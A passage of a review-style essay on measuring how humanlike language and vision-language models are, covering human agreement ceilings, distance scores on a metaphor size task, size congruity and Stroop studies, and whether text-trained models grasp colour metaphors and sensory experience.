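People also differ from one another in the words they come up with. A model can't be expected to match one group of people better than a second group does, so the agreement between two human groups sets a ceiling on any score of this kind.

Two groups of people can give different answers by chance alone. Suppose the 74 people in the size study had all answered the same question, and their real preferences were split 34/25/41 among three options. If we divided them at random into two halves of 37, the halves would differ by about 13 points of total variation distance on average. A model 13 points from one half would be as close to it as the other half typically is.

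Researchers estimate the ceiling in two ways. One is to split the people they already have. *The Grounding Gap* did this with data in which about 30 people described each of 354 concepts. It split the people at random 1,000 times, correlated the two halves' results each time and averaged the correlations. Half a group gives noisier results than a whole one, so a standard adjustment, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates the correlation for full groups from the correlation $r$ between halves:

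$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

For the abstract words this gave 0.924, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 between halves.

The other way is to ask new people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 30 new participants answer 30 of its items, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. The correlation was still 0.97 when another 30 people saw slightly different wording. Wu and colleagues used both methods. Their $R^2$ of 0.93 for people comes from splitting the participants, and they also reran 15 of their experiments with new participants.

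HLB reports no such ceiling, so readers can't tell whether a score of 66.5 is close to human. The ceiling probably varies by experiment, since two groups of people choosing between *she* and *he* should agree closely, while two groups giving free associations to *post* may not. Splitting the human answers in half and comparing the halves would have given an estimate for each experiment without new data.

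### The size task, measured by distance

Yao and colleagues report no ceiling either, but their shares do allow distances. For small ideas, people chose the big, medium and small objects 33.97%, 25.40% and 40.63% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo chose them 24.53%, 26.72% and 48.75% of the time. The gaps are 9.44, 1.32 and 8.12, so the total variation distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9.44 + 1.32 + 8.12) = 9.4 \text{ points}.$$

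Random guessing, which gives each object 33.33%, is only 7.9 points from people's answers, so by this measure it is more humanlike than GPT-3.5-turbo.

The table shows the same calculation for several models. It also gives the shift from the previous section, a measure of how much the idea's size affects the choice of object.

| | Distance from people, big ideas | Distance from people, small ideas | Shift |
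|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Random guesser | 15.2 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 15.3 | 9.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 7.1 | 13.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.0 | 9.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 7.6 | 22.9 |

The guesser does well on small ideas because people's preference there is weak. Their shares aren't far from a third each, so any shares near a third score well. Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo are almost equally far from people on small ideas, but Vicuna ignores size while GPT-3.5-turbo follows it more strongly than people do. Qwen-7B-Chat easily beats the guesser on big ideas, but only because it favors big objects whatever the idea. A distance has no sign, so it has to be read together with the direction of the effect.

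These figures also make the models look closer to people than HLB's would, because they compare shares pooled over 128 questions. A model could avoid people's most common answer on every question and still have the same totals. Jensen-Shannon divergence makes the pooled shares look even closer. On HLB's scale, GPT-3.5-turbo would score 99.2 for small ideas and the guesser 99.4.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the guesser into the score. They combined 20 sets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys, and rated 45 models with

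$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\text{TVD}(\text{people},\text{guesser})}\right),$$

so that 0 is as good as guessing and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than guessing. The formula breaks down when people split evenly, since it then divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the guesser's average distance over the whole dataset. This choice matters for results like those in the table. On small ideas GPT-3.5-turbo would score −19 with the guesser's distance for small ideas alone, and 18 with the average for big and small ideas together.

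Besides guessing, a useful comparison is an imaginary respondent who gives the overall human distribution of answers under every condition. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Beyond Averages*, using a 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans in their twenties said what instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. The experiment was unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen its results in training. On whether to buy at all, the imaginary respondent came closer to people's answers than any model did. Four models answered yes under every promotion and still had a divergence of only 0.025, against 0.209 for guessing, because people said yes about 95% of the time. On which brand to buy, the best model had a divergence of 0.014, against 0.074 for the imaginary respondent, which is good evidence that it took the promotions into account roughly as people did.

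Another solution is to score the direction and size of effects separately. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 well-established studies with models as participants and gave two scores. The first is the probability that the human and model data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The second compares the sizes of the effects. They rejected ordinary correlation for the second score because a model that exaggerates every effect tenfold would correlate perfectly with people. Wu and colleagues' $R^2$ has the same limitation, and they report a distance beside it.

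### Telling the model to consider size

Yao and colleagues also ran their questions with an extra instruction, "Consider the semantic size of the given abstract word." GPT-4o's share of matching choices rose from 50.47% to 70.47% for big ideas and from 42.97% to 66.41% for small ones. Its distance from people also rose, from 3.8 to 21.9 points for big ideas and from 7.6 to 25.8 for small ones. With the instruction, GPT-4o was further from people than the random guesser on both, and its shift was 53.4, more than three times people's.

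Yao and colleagues interpret these results as showing that most models moved closer to human reasoning. But by total variation distance, averaged over big and small ideas, 10 of the 21 models moved closer to people and 11, including all four GPT models, moved away. A few models moved very little in either direction. Most of the models that moved closer had previously responded weakly to size.

The disagreement comes from treating the matching object as the correct answer. A researcher can do that, and then 70% is better than 50%. But for big ideas, just over half of people's answers were the medium or small object, perhaps because of the sound of a word or a private association. The original question allowed this, since it asked only which metaphor fits best. The instruction reveals the researchers' hypothesis, and a model that follows instructions well applies it. This makes the model more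 accurate by the researchers' rule but less like people who never heard the rule.

No human group received the instruction to consider size, so the results don't show that GPT-4o differs from people given the same instruction. With it, people might also choose the matching object 70% of the time, and GPT-4o's gaps of 22 and 26 points would shrink to almost nothing. It isn't safe to guess what people would do, because Schröder and colleagues found that even small changes of wording affect people and models differently. Yi-34B-Chat responded strangely to the instruction, choosing the big object for 61% of small ideas, up from 36%, as if the mention of size were a hint to pick something large. To measure humanlikeness with the instruction, the researchers would have to give it to people as well.

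### Do better models come closer to people?

The GPT models' results suggest that a model can become less like people as it gets better at a task. Larger studies have since found this well beyond metaphor tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarizes replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, though the effects were often larger than in people.

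*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them. The average error in *d* was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three stronger frontier models. Dividing by the spread may explain part of this error, because *d* becomes very large when a model's answers hardly vary, even if the gap is about right. Chiron, a model trained further on 63 human studies, came closer to people's results than all of these models on 15 studies it hadn't seen.

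Stronger models don't always show this distortion. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used experiments from operations management and found that larger models generally came closer to the human distributions.

Post-training may matter more than a model's size. It turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with assistants on data from 208,021 participants. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the answer each person chose, so they needed no categories or runs. Base models predicted people's answers better than the assistants made from them in almost every comparison, and the gap was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The gap also grew over time, from an effect size of 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5,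 while base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards correct or helpful answers at the expense of ordinary human ones. HLB couldn't have shown this gap because most of its 20 models were assistants.

SimBench seems to contradict them, since its best base model scored 15.9 and its best assistant scored 40.8. However, the two studies collected different data. Hu and colleagues read base models' answers from token probabilities but asked assistants to state a distribution of answers, which may be a different skill from answering as a person would.

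Even on stated distributions, post-training helped only where people largely agreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement rose and became a loss above about 0.8. On this scale, people's pooled answers on the size task come to 0.96 for big ideas and 0.98 for small ones. People may divide less evenly on single questions, but if they don't, an assistant starts at a disadvantage on the size task.

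## Judging size when the print and the meaning conflict

The question of whether a lion is larger than an ant has a right answer, unlike those in Yao and colleagues' forced-choice size task, and adults nearly always get it right. Psychologists learn from such easy questions by making them slightly harder and measuring how much longer people take or how many more mistakes they make. This method is awkward to use with a language model. GPT-3's response time, for example, increased with the length of the prompt but not with the difficulty of the question, so researchers had to measure something else.

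### Large print and small print

People compare two things faster, or with fewer mistakes, when the name of the larger thing is in the larger print. Psychologists call this the size congruity effect. In Rubinsten and Henik's experiment with pairs like *ant-LION*, it appeared whether people judged the size of the animals or of the print. But in 1975 Allan Paivio found the effect with pictures of animals and not with their names.

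Shen, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay Between the Object and Its Symbol*, studied when a conflict between print size and meaning affects judgments of size. They made 24 pairs of Chinese words, such as the words for *sesame seed* and *radish*, and showed one word at 144 points and the other at 36. Forty students judged which object was larger or smaller in real life. They were right 97.8% of the time when print and meaning agreed and 94.9% when the two conflicted. They were also slightly faster when the two agreed (1,157 milliseconds against 1,184), but that difference wasn't statistically reliable. Another forty students judged the print size instead. They took about half as long, and the words' meanings had no detectable effect on their performance.

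In the last experiment, students had to attend to both the print and the meaning, because they looked at each pair for three seconds before a cue told them which to judge. They then took 628 milliseconds to compare the objects in congruent pairs and 782 in incongruent ones. Judgments of print slowed even more, from 564 to 739, while accuracy hardly changed. The same words thus affected accuracy in one experiment and speed in another. The meaning also interfered with judgments of print only when people were thinking about it, which makes sense, since anyone can see which word is bigger without reading it.

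Bo Yao and colleagues, whose 2022 paper began with the 110 metaphor questions, also varied the print size of single words and found that the effect for abstract words was comparable to the one for concrete words. It was large when people judged how big the word's meaning was, and significantly smaller when they judged how emotional the word was. A model that responded to print size in the same way whatever the question would therefore not behave as people do.

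In the better-known Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see a color word in ink of another color, such as RED in blue, and have to name the ink color. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. The word's meaning interferes with a judgment about its print, which is the reverse of the conflict in the ant and lion comparison.

### An experiment rewritten as text

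Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce five such effects in GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). GPT-4 came out while they were writing, so their results are dated, but anyone who gives a reaction-time experiment to a text-only model still faces the same problems.

They replaced reaction time with a confidence measure based on token probabilities. GPT-3 answered yes or no to questions such as "Is COW bigger than ant?", and its confidence was the probability of the right answer as a share of the two:

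$$c = \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.40 to everything else. Its confidence is 0.75 if "yes" is right and 0.25 if "no" is right. A model with no preference between the two scores 0.5.

GPT-3 took only text as input, so the researchers couldn't vary the print size and instead put one of the two names in capitals. *COW* and *ant* made a congruent pair, and *cow* and *ANT* made an incongruent one. In some versions they also put spaces between the letters, which made the words harder to recognize.

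They also had only one participant, because GPT-3 gave the same probabilities every time it received the same prompt. To get more data, they asked each question in many wordings. They swapped the order of the animals, asked about "bigger" or "smaller", used singular or plural names, and tried 30 combinations of labels and punctuation around the question. This gave 240 wordings for each pair of animals, in both the congruent and incongruent versions.

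Finally, they dropped any pair of animals on which GPT-3's confidence was above .99 in both versions or below .6 in both. The table shows the average confidence on the remaining pairs.

| Comparison | Print and meaning conflict | Print and meaning agree | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven animals from Paivio's size ratings | .67 | .74 | 17 |
| Three-letter animals | .61 | .68 | 12 |
| Four-letter animals | .68 | .72 | 5 |
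| Five-letter animals | .68 | .74 | 12 |
| Three-letter animals, spaced letters | .63 | .67 | 6 |
| Four-letter animals, spaced letters | .64 | .70 | 9 |
| Five-letter animals, spaced letters | .76 | .78 | 11 |
| Number words, "less" or "greater" | .88 | .82 | 36 |
| Number words, "smaller" or "larger" | .79 | .83 | 36 |

All seven comparisons of animals show the human direction, by two to seven points. Three of them reuse animals from other rows, but the agreement is still hard to attribute to chance. For numbers, GPT-3 was six points *less* confident on congruent pairs when the question used "less" or "greater", a gap about as large as most of those for animals. When the question used "smaller" or "larger", the effect returned to the human direction. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge the reversal in their results, but their abstract lists size congruity among the effects they found without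 mentioning the reversal.

The wording may explain part of the difference. In the number questions, the prompt gave values to two letters, one of them a capital, and then asked, for instance, whether X was larger than y. X is larger than y in print, whatever their values. "Greater" doesn't invite this reading, so the effect with "larger" could come from an ambiguity in the question. This ambiguity doesn't explain the reversal with "greater", which people don't show. People compare digits such as 3 and 5 faster when the larger number is in larger print.

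GPT-3 was just as sensitive to wording on the other effects. It recognized a four-letter word more confidently after a related word than after an unrelated one (.76 against .56) when the earlier word came in a sentence. When the earlier word stood alone, it was slightly less confident after a related word (.74 against .79). It was more confident comparing animals that differed more in size, which people also compare faster, but less confident comparing months that were further apart.

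### What the substitutions cost

Using confidence as a stand-in for reaction time assumes that speed and accuracy change together. Shaki and colleagues liken confidence to the error rate, which psychologists usually report alongside reaction time. In Shen and colleagues' last experiment, however, people were about 150 milliseconds slower to compare objects in incongruent pairs but not reliably less accurate. A measure modeled on error rates could miss such an effect.

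GPT-3 was also a very different participant from the students. They knew the answers and were right about 95% of the time even when the print misled them. GPT-3's average confidence in the right answer was mostly between .6 and .75. Capital letters swayed a model that was unsure whether a goat is bigger than a duck, and that isn't the same as slowing down someone who knows. A more capable model would be close to certain about nearly all these pairs, and the .99 rule would then remove them, leaving nothing to measure. (Models that write out their reasoning do take longer over some questions, so the length of the reasoning might serve as a rough reaction time, but GPT-3 had nothing of the sort.)

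Capital letters are probably the weakest of the substitutions, since writers use them for emphasis more than for size. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the case of letters in test questions for nine language models. In all seven that answer without reasoning first, capitalizing a phrase increased its attention weights, which determine how much each piece of a text influences the processing of the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the key phrase in capitals and everything else in lowercase raised the phrase's share of attention by about two percentage points and accuracy by 1.85. Alternating capitals and small letters raised attention even more but lowered accuracy.

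GPT-3 may therefore have treated COW as emphasized rather than large. Emphasis doesn't indicate which animal is bigger, but a model could easily learn to associate it with "more" of whatever the question is about. One way to check is to ask which animal is faster or older. If capitals also change those answers, the model isn't treating them as a sign of size in particular.

Emphasis may also play some part in people's judgments. *The abstract concept of perceived power is embodied to a lesser extent* tested Chinese–English bilinguals, who judged the physical size of words. They responded faster and made fewer errors when high-power words such as *king* were in large bold print than in small thin print. Print made no such difference to low-power words, although a simple match between size and meaning should have made them easier in small print.

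Capitals hardly affected the two reasoning models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, typically changing their accuracy by less than half a point. Repeating Shaki and colleagues' experiment on a current reasoning model might therefore show no effect, and we would learn little from that result about whether the model connects size in print with size in the world.

Using many wordings in place of many people made the statistics look much stronger than they are. For the Paivio animals, 17 pairs in 240 wordings and two versions make 8,160 queries, and the significance test treats every one as an independent observation. But two queries that differ only in having a colon or a semicolon after the label aren't independent in the way that two participants are. The reported test statistic also implies that single queries had a standard deviation of about 35 points, five times the size of the effect.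 Shen and colleagues ran their tests twice, once across people and once across word pairs, so that a few odd pairs couldn't produce the result. The equivalent here would be a test across the 17 pairs.

The exclusions have costs of their own. Pairs above .99 in both versions can differ by less than a point, so removing them raises the average gap, although it doesn't favor either direction. The lower cutoff makes some sense, because a model that doesn't know which animal is bigger can't have a congruent and an incongruent version of the question. Yet it would also remove a pair on which confidence rose from .2 to .5, a larger effect than any in the table. Six four-letter animals make 15 pairs, and only five of those survived. (The paper lists five five-letter animals, which make ten pairs, but reports 12, so the list is probably incomplete.)

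Shaki and colleagues also ask whether GPT-3 imitated these effects or developed them independently. Its training data probably included papers about them, but the researchers argue that it could hardly have turned "people respond faster" into higher probabilities for the right answers. That is a fair reply to the worry about contamination, though the model could still have learned the effects from how writers use capitals in millions of ordinary texts.

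### Showing the model real print

Researchers can show models that read images the same displays they show people, so the capital letters are unnecessary. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 such models 4,410 questions about pictures with conflicting information. Some were Stroop items, and others were flanker items, in which the model had to identify a central letter or number and ignore its neighbors. The rest used more realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" written over it. On the standard versions, average accuracy was .852 when the two sources of information agreed and .567 when they conflicted.

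The results by type of question look quite different:

| What the model had to report, and what conflicted with it | Agree | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ink color, against the word | .968 | .931 |
| Central letter, against its neighbors | .873 | .860 |
| Object, against a word written over the picture | .977 | .813 |
| General knowledge, against the scene in the picture | .951 | .694 |
| Mood, style or shape, against a written description | .971 | .562 |

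The first two gaps are not statistically reliable. The average model therefore barely showed the expected effect on the classic Stroop task, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect as robust across all tasks. The large drops came from pictures with misleading words or scenes.

The overall figures also don't match the detailed ones. The lowest accuracy without conflict on any standard task is .859, so the average across those tasks can't be .852. Wang and colleagues give the flanker gap as .43 to .45 in their discussion, but it is .013 for letters and .035 for numbers in their detailed results. The direction of the effect is reliable for the realistic pictures, but the reported drop from .852 to .567 is not a reliable measure of its size.

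Wang and colleagues used the number of parameters in a model in place of reaction time. They drew on experiments in which people must answer at a fixed moment. People guess when they have very little time. With slightly more time, the misleading information leads them to do worse than chance on conflicting items, and with enough time they recover. On harder questions that combined two conflicts, small models were at chance, while larger ones did well on congruent items but fell below chance on conflicting ones. On the easier questions, the large models mostly overcame the conflict.

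The resemblance between larger models and people given more time is suggestive. But a person at 200 milliseconds differs from the same person at 600 only in time, whereas small and large models usually differ in training data and design as well. Even the largest models never recovered on the hard questions, although people eventually do.

Xiaoyang Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a subtler human pattern. People handle a conflicting Stroop item better if the previous one also conflicted, which psychologists attribute to the first conflict putting them on their guard. Hu showed 13 models pictures of two color words and asked for both ink colors in order. Hu measured the log probability of the correct second color, which can reveal a difference even when a model gets every answer right. In 12 of the 13 models, that probability was higher on a conflicting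 second word if the first had also conflicted. The exception, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, answered every item correctly, so the task was probably too easy for it.

A simpler explanation, which Hu raises as a limitation, is that the conflict may have clarified the task. If the first word is RED in red, the answer "red" fits both naming the ink and reading the word, but if it is RED in blue, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink. The model's first answer is part of the text it continues when it writes its second, so after a conflict that text already contains a clear example of the rule.

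Hu also found a group of internal features in one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, that were more active after a conflict. Switching them off raised errors on conflicting second words from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a conflicting one, with little effect on congruent second words. These features evidently help the model name the ink despite the word. It is harder to tell whether this resembles human vigilance, because the features are active in many other contexts.

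### Reading first

A model may fail at the Stroop task simply because it reads whatever text is in a picture. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on CLIP and SigLIP-2, two contrastive models. These models score how well a caption matches a picture rather than generating text, so the researchers took the best-scoring caption as the answer. They made 100 pictures, showing each of ten color words in each of ten ink colors.

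Given captions like "The text says red", CLIP chose the right word for 97.8% of the pictures in which the word and the ink color conflicted. Given captions about the ink color, CLIP chose correctly for 20% of these pictures and SigLIP-2 for 5.6%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Both models were perfect on the congruent pictures, but a model that read the word and ignored the ink would be too.

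The study's controls show that a word doesn't have to mean a color to interfere with CLIP's naming of the ink. Its letters only have to match the letters in a caption. When the letters had no contrast with the background, CLIP named the ink every time. With scrambled words such as GRIV in place of real color words, it named the ink in 78% of pictures. That result alone might suggest that the word's meaning causes the interference, as one would expect in people. But when the researchers printed the made-up word *zarp* in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colors, CLIP chose "zarp" every time.

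Teker and colleagues also altered CLIP's internal representation of the pictures. Shifting it toward another word changed the model's preference in every case, while shifting it toward another ink color did so in only 37% of cases.

Models that write their answers are less rigid. LLaVA, which uses a version of CLIP to process images, named only the ink color in 54.4% of the conflicting pictures. Qwen2-VL named the ink color between 24% and 97% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. It did best when they asked for "the color of the letters". When they told it to ignore the written word, it named the ink color only 31% of the time, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the word. With that much variation, a single Stroop score mainly reflects how well one prompt worked.

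A habit of reading first doesn't fully explain how newer models behave either. On Stroop items, 37 of 43 models in Wang and colleagues' study were about equally good at naming the ink and reading the word. With words written over objects, 35 of 47 did clearly better when asked about the word than about the object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six image-reading models conflicting information from text and pictures and varied how reliable each source was. An ideal observer gives the more reliable source more weight, and people roughly do the same when combining their senses. The models shifted their weights in the right direction, which a model that always put text first would not do, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

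The size congruity effect in GPT-3 can't come from processing a word's meaning before its printed size, because GPT-3 received no images. That explanation would also predict the wrong result for a model that reads images. Print size would barely affect such a model, so the animals would be easy to compare whatever size their names were printed.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the models *ant* and *lion* in different sizes of real print and asking separately which animal is larger and which word is larger. When the print size conflicted with the objects' real sizes, students who knew the question in advance made a few more mistakes about the objects but no more about the print. A model that reads first should instead compare the animals correctly but call *lion* the larger word even when it is in smaller print.

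## Colour metaphors judged by painters, colour-blind people and a text-trained model

In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which color goes with math, with shame and with the invented word *gricker*. Unlike the models in the Stroop studies, which were given the ink color, GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone. The researchers wanted to know whether people have to see color to understand talk about it, or whether the way people write about color is enough. This is one form of the grounding question of whether a learner can pick up the sensory side of a word's meaning from text. Supporters of the embodied view doubt it, while supporters of the statistical view think that the patterns in which words occur together carry most of what matters.

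### Twelve colors and an invented word

Nadler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with three groups of people whose experience of color differs, whereas most human-model comparisons use one group. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, more than 500 men with ordinary color vision and over 150 color-blind men took part, and professional painters joined for a later part of the study. The researchers recruited men because color blindness is more common among them, and because men and women might perceive color differently. They asked GPT-3.5 each question more than 100 times.

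For each word, participants chose the best and worst matches from a list of a dozen colours. Only a few of the words, such as *grass* and *blood*, have an obvious colour. The words also included emotions, academic subjects, the numbers one to five (as words and as digits) and made-up words such as *ambous* and *smeex*.

People agreed on colours more than chance would predict. Around 20% to 40% of them chose the most popular colour for any given word, whether or not they were colour-blind. If people had picked at random, each colour would have received about 8% of the choices, and the most popular colour in a group of 150 would have received about 12%. People most often chose blue for *math* and grey for *gricker*.

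GPT-3.5 also had strong preferences. It matched math with blue more consistently than people did, but it overwhelmingly matched *gricker* with green. Across all the words, the two groups of men had similar associations, and GPT-3.5's were far from both. Its consistency isn't comparable with the 20% to 40% agreement among people, because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times.

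Resemblance to real words can suggest a color for the invented words, which were supposed to have no color associations from reading. In AIhub's interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Douglas Guilbeault points out that a word like *glicker* recalls *glint*, *gleam* and *glimmer*. By the same reasoning, *gricker* could recall both *gray* and *green*, which share its first two letters. People and the model may both have guessed from such resemblances and chosen different colors, in which case the difference is weak evidence about the role of eyesight.

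### Asking for the opposite

A model could match math with blue just because the two words often appear near each other. Nadler and colleagues therefore asked follow-up questions that a model couldn't answer from that pairing alone. Asked which color is the opposite of math, people most often chose pink, while GPT-3.5 most often chose purple, which is next to blue on the color wheel. Guilbeault told Stanford that the model's answers to such questions were often "nonsensical".

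Asking for the opposite colour of math is a good test because hardly anyone can have written about it, so the model had no answer to memorize. It is harder to say what a wrong answer would be, since pink isn't the opposite of blue on a colour wheel either. English speakers do often set blue against pink, for example for baby boys and girls, and the men in the study may have drawn on that custom. It is common in books and on websites, so a model could have learned it from text alone. GPT-3.5's answer of purple may therefore reflect poor use of its training text rather than something missing from that text.

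A stricter test would need no human answers. If purple were GPT-3.5's second choice for math, after blue, the model would contradict its own associations by calling purple the opposite of math.

The researchers also asked for interpretations of familiar colour metaphors ("They were on red alert") and new ones ("It was a very pink party"), and for the reasoning behind each interpretation. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, quotes part of the model's explanation of the party: "Pink is often associated with happiness, love, and kindness". This is sensible, but general enough to apply equally well to a pink card. The model failed more often on new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy".

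Nadler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's explanations drew on the experience of color less often than people's did. This is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding, because a text-trained model that described how burgundy looks to it would be making the description up. GPT-3.5's difficulty with opposites and new metaphors is better evidence, because it concerns what the model can do with associations it already has.

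### What the color-blind men and the painters add

GPT-3.5 differed much more from both colour-blind men and men with ordinary vision than the two groups differed from each other. The difference between the groups gives a baseline for judging whether the model's distance from people is large. A random split of the men would also have given a baseline, but comparing colour-blind men with the others is more demanding because the two groups differ in their experience of colour, the kind of experience under study.

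McNulty and Guilbeault interpret the similarity between the two groups in opposite ways. McNulty writes that it suggests visual perception isn't necessarily required to understand colour metaphors, contrary to what the researchers expected. Guilbeault argues in the AIhub interview that it supports the embodied view. He reasons that if colour-blind men had relied on word statistics, their answers should have been closer to the model's than the other men's were, and they weren't.

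Neither argument is very strong. Most colour-blind men see colours and mainly confuse certain ones, such as some reds and greens, so their similarity to other men can't show how someone with no experience of colour would answer. Guilbeault's argument assumes that any two learners who rely on text will end up with similar associations. But GPT-3.5 learned from far more text than anyone could read, and by a different method, so for reasons unrelated to sight it could differ from a person who relied on words.

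Painters, by contrast, have more experience with colour than most people. People in general referred to the experience of colour more often than GPT-3.5 did, and painters did so most often. This gradation, which a single human average would have hidden, is the study's best evidence that experience with colour affects how people interpret colour language, because painters differ from other people in fewer ways than a model does.

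Painters differ from non-painters in more than what they have seen. They have also spent years talking and reading about color, and people who think in colors may be likelier to take up painting. The size of the painters' advantage also depends on how one describes it. McNulty reports that they were significantly better at "correctly interpreting" new metaphors. *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, a Cognitive Science Society summary for general readers, describes their interpretations as the most perceptually rich. A rich interpretation isn't necessarily more accurate, and it's not obvious what the correct reading of a burgundy man would be, since he could be angry, embarrassed or drunk.

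### How much of the senses is in text?

Ethan Nadler told Stanford that language models "should nail color metaphors if the answer is purely statistical". A failure by GPT-3.5, a single model from 2022, is only weak evidence that the answer isn't purely statistical, because a better model might have learned more from the same text. Success is easier to interpret, because a text-only model must have got the information from text.

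In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the limits across a much wider vocabulary. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with published norms. Seven scales, including semantic size and emotional arousal, came from the Glasgow Norms. The other eleven came from the Lancaster Norms, in which 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, such as touch, and through actions of five body parts, such as the legs.

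For each scale, the researchers tested whether a run of the model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no shortfall in the model's agreement.

| Model | Training | Glasgow scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
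| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Agreeing with a person as well as a second person does is a fairly low bar, because individual ratings are noisy and a model that predicts the average rating will usually do better. Xu and colleagues also had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each body part, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale, which makes a shortfall on the sense and action scales harder to detect. The models still fell short on those scales nearly every time, so the pattern is probably real.

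The paper's earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports how closely GPT-3.5's ratings of words correlated with people's. The correlation was above 0.90 for how good or bad a word feels, 0.27 for how much people experience the thing by seeing it, and 0.38 for how much they experience it through actions of the foot and leg.

The models at first replied that they had no biological body and so couldn't experience the words. Xu and colleagues then changed the question to how far "human beings" experience them. The study therefore measures whether a model can report people's bodily experience. That makes the low scores more striking, because a well-read person with no sense of smell could presumably say which things smell.

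### Similarity is easier than experience

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues got much better results in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) by asking about similarity instead. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of two stimuli, such as two tones or two colours, and asked how similar they were. Colours were described by hex codes, the six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue on web pages. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings.

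The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colors, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The low figure for consonants counts less against the models because two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have seen them in training.

Like Western listeners, GPT-3 rated two notes an octave apart as clearly more alike than notes slightly closer together. The correlations stayed high when the tones were shifted slightly off standard pitches, so the models evidently weren't just relying on a memorized table of notes.

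GPT-4's comparisons of colours correlate with people's even when it has no colour codes to do arithmetic on. The correlation fell only to 0.79 when Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with ordinary colour names, and it was still 0.53 when they replaced each colour with words that people associate with it.

These findings are more compatible with those of Xu and colleagues than they seem. People often write about how colors relate to one another, such as how similar orange is to red. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that simple counts of which words occur together partly recover the arrangement of colors in human perception, and that language models come closer. Writers rarely have reason, however, to mention how much of our experience of a hammer comes through the arm. Nadler and colleagues' opposites and new metaphors differ from both,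 because they require linking a color to something that has no color.

Some of this knowledge may also fail to reach a model's answers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations of colours with a standard map of how people perceive them. The match was strongest in the early and middle layers and weakened toward the output, where the model predicts the next word. The size probes showed a similar gap between the information in a model and its choices.

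People blind from birth offer a harder test of the embodied view than color-blind men do. The 2021 study cites research in which they showed a striking understanding of which colors are similar and what colors objects have. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain evidence that sighted and blind people share color knowledge learned from language, and that sighted people also have color knowledge learned from seeing. If so, the two camps in the grounding debate are partly describing different knowledge, and a text-trained model might have a good deal of the knowledge that comes from language but none that comes from seeing.

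### Do images help?

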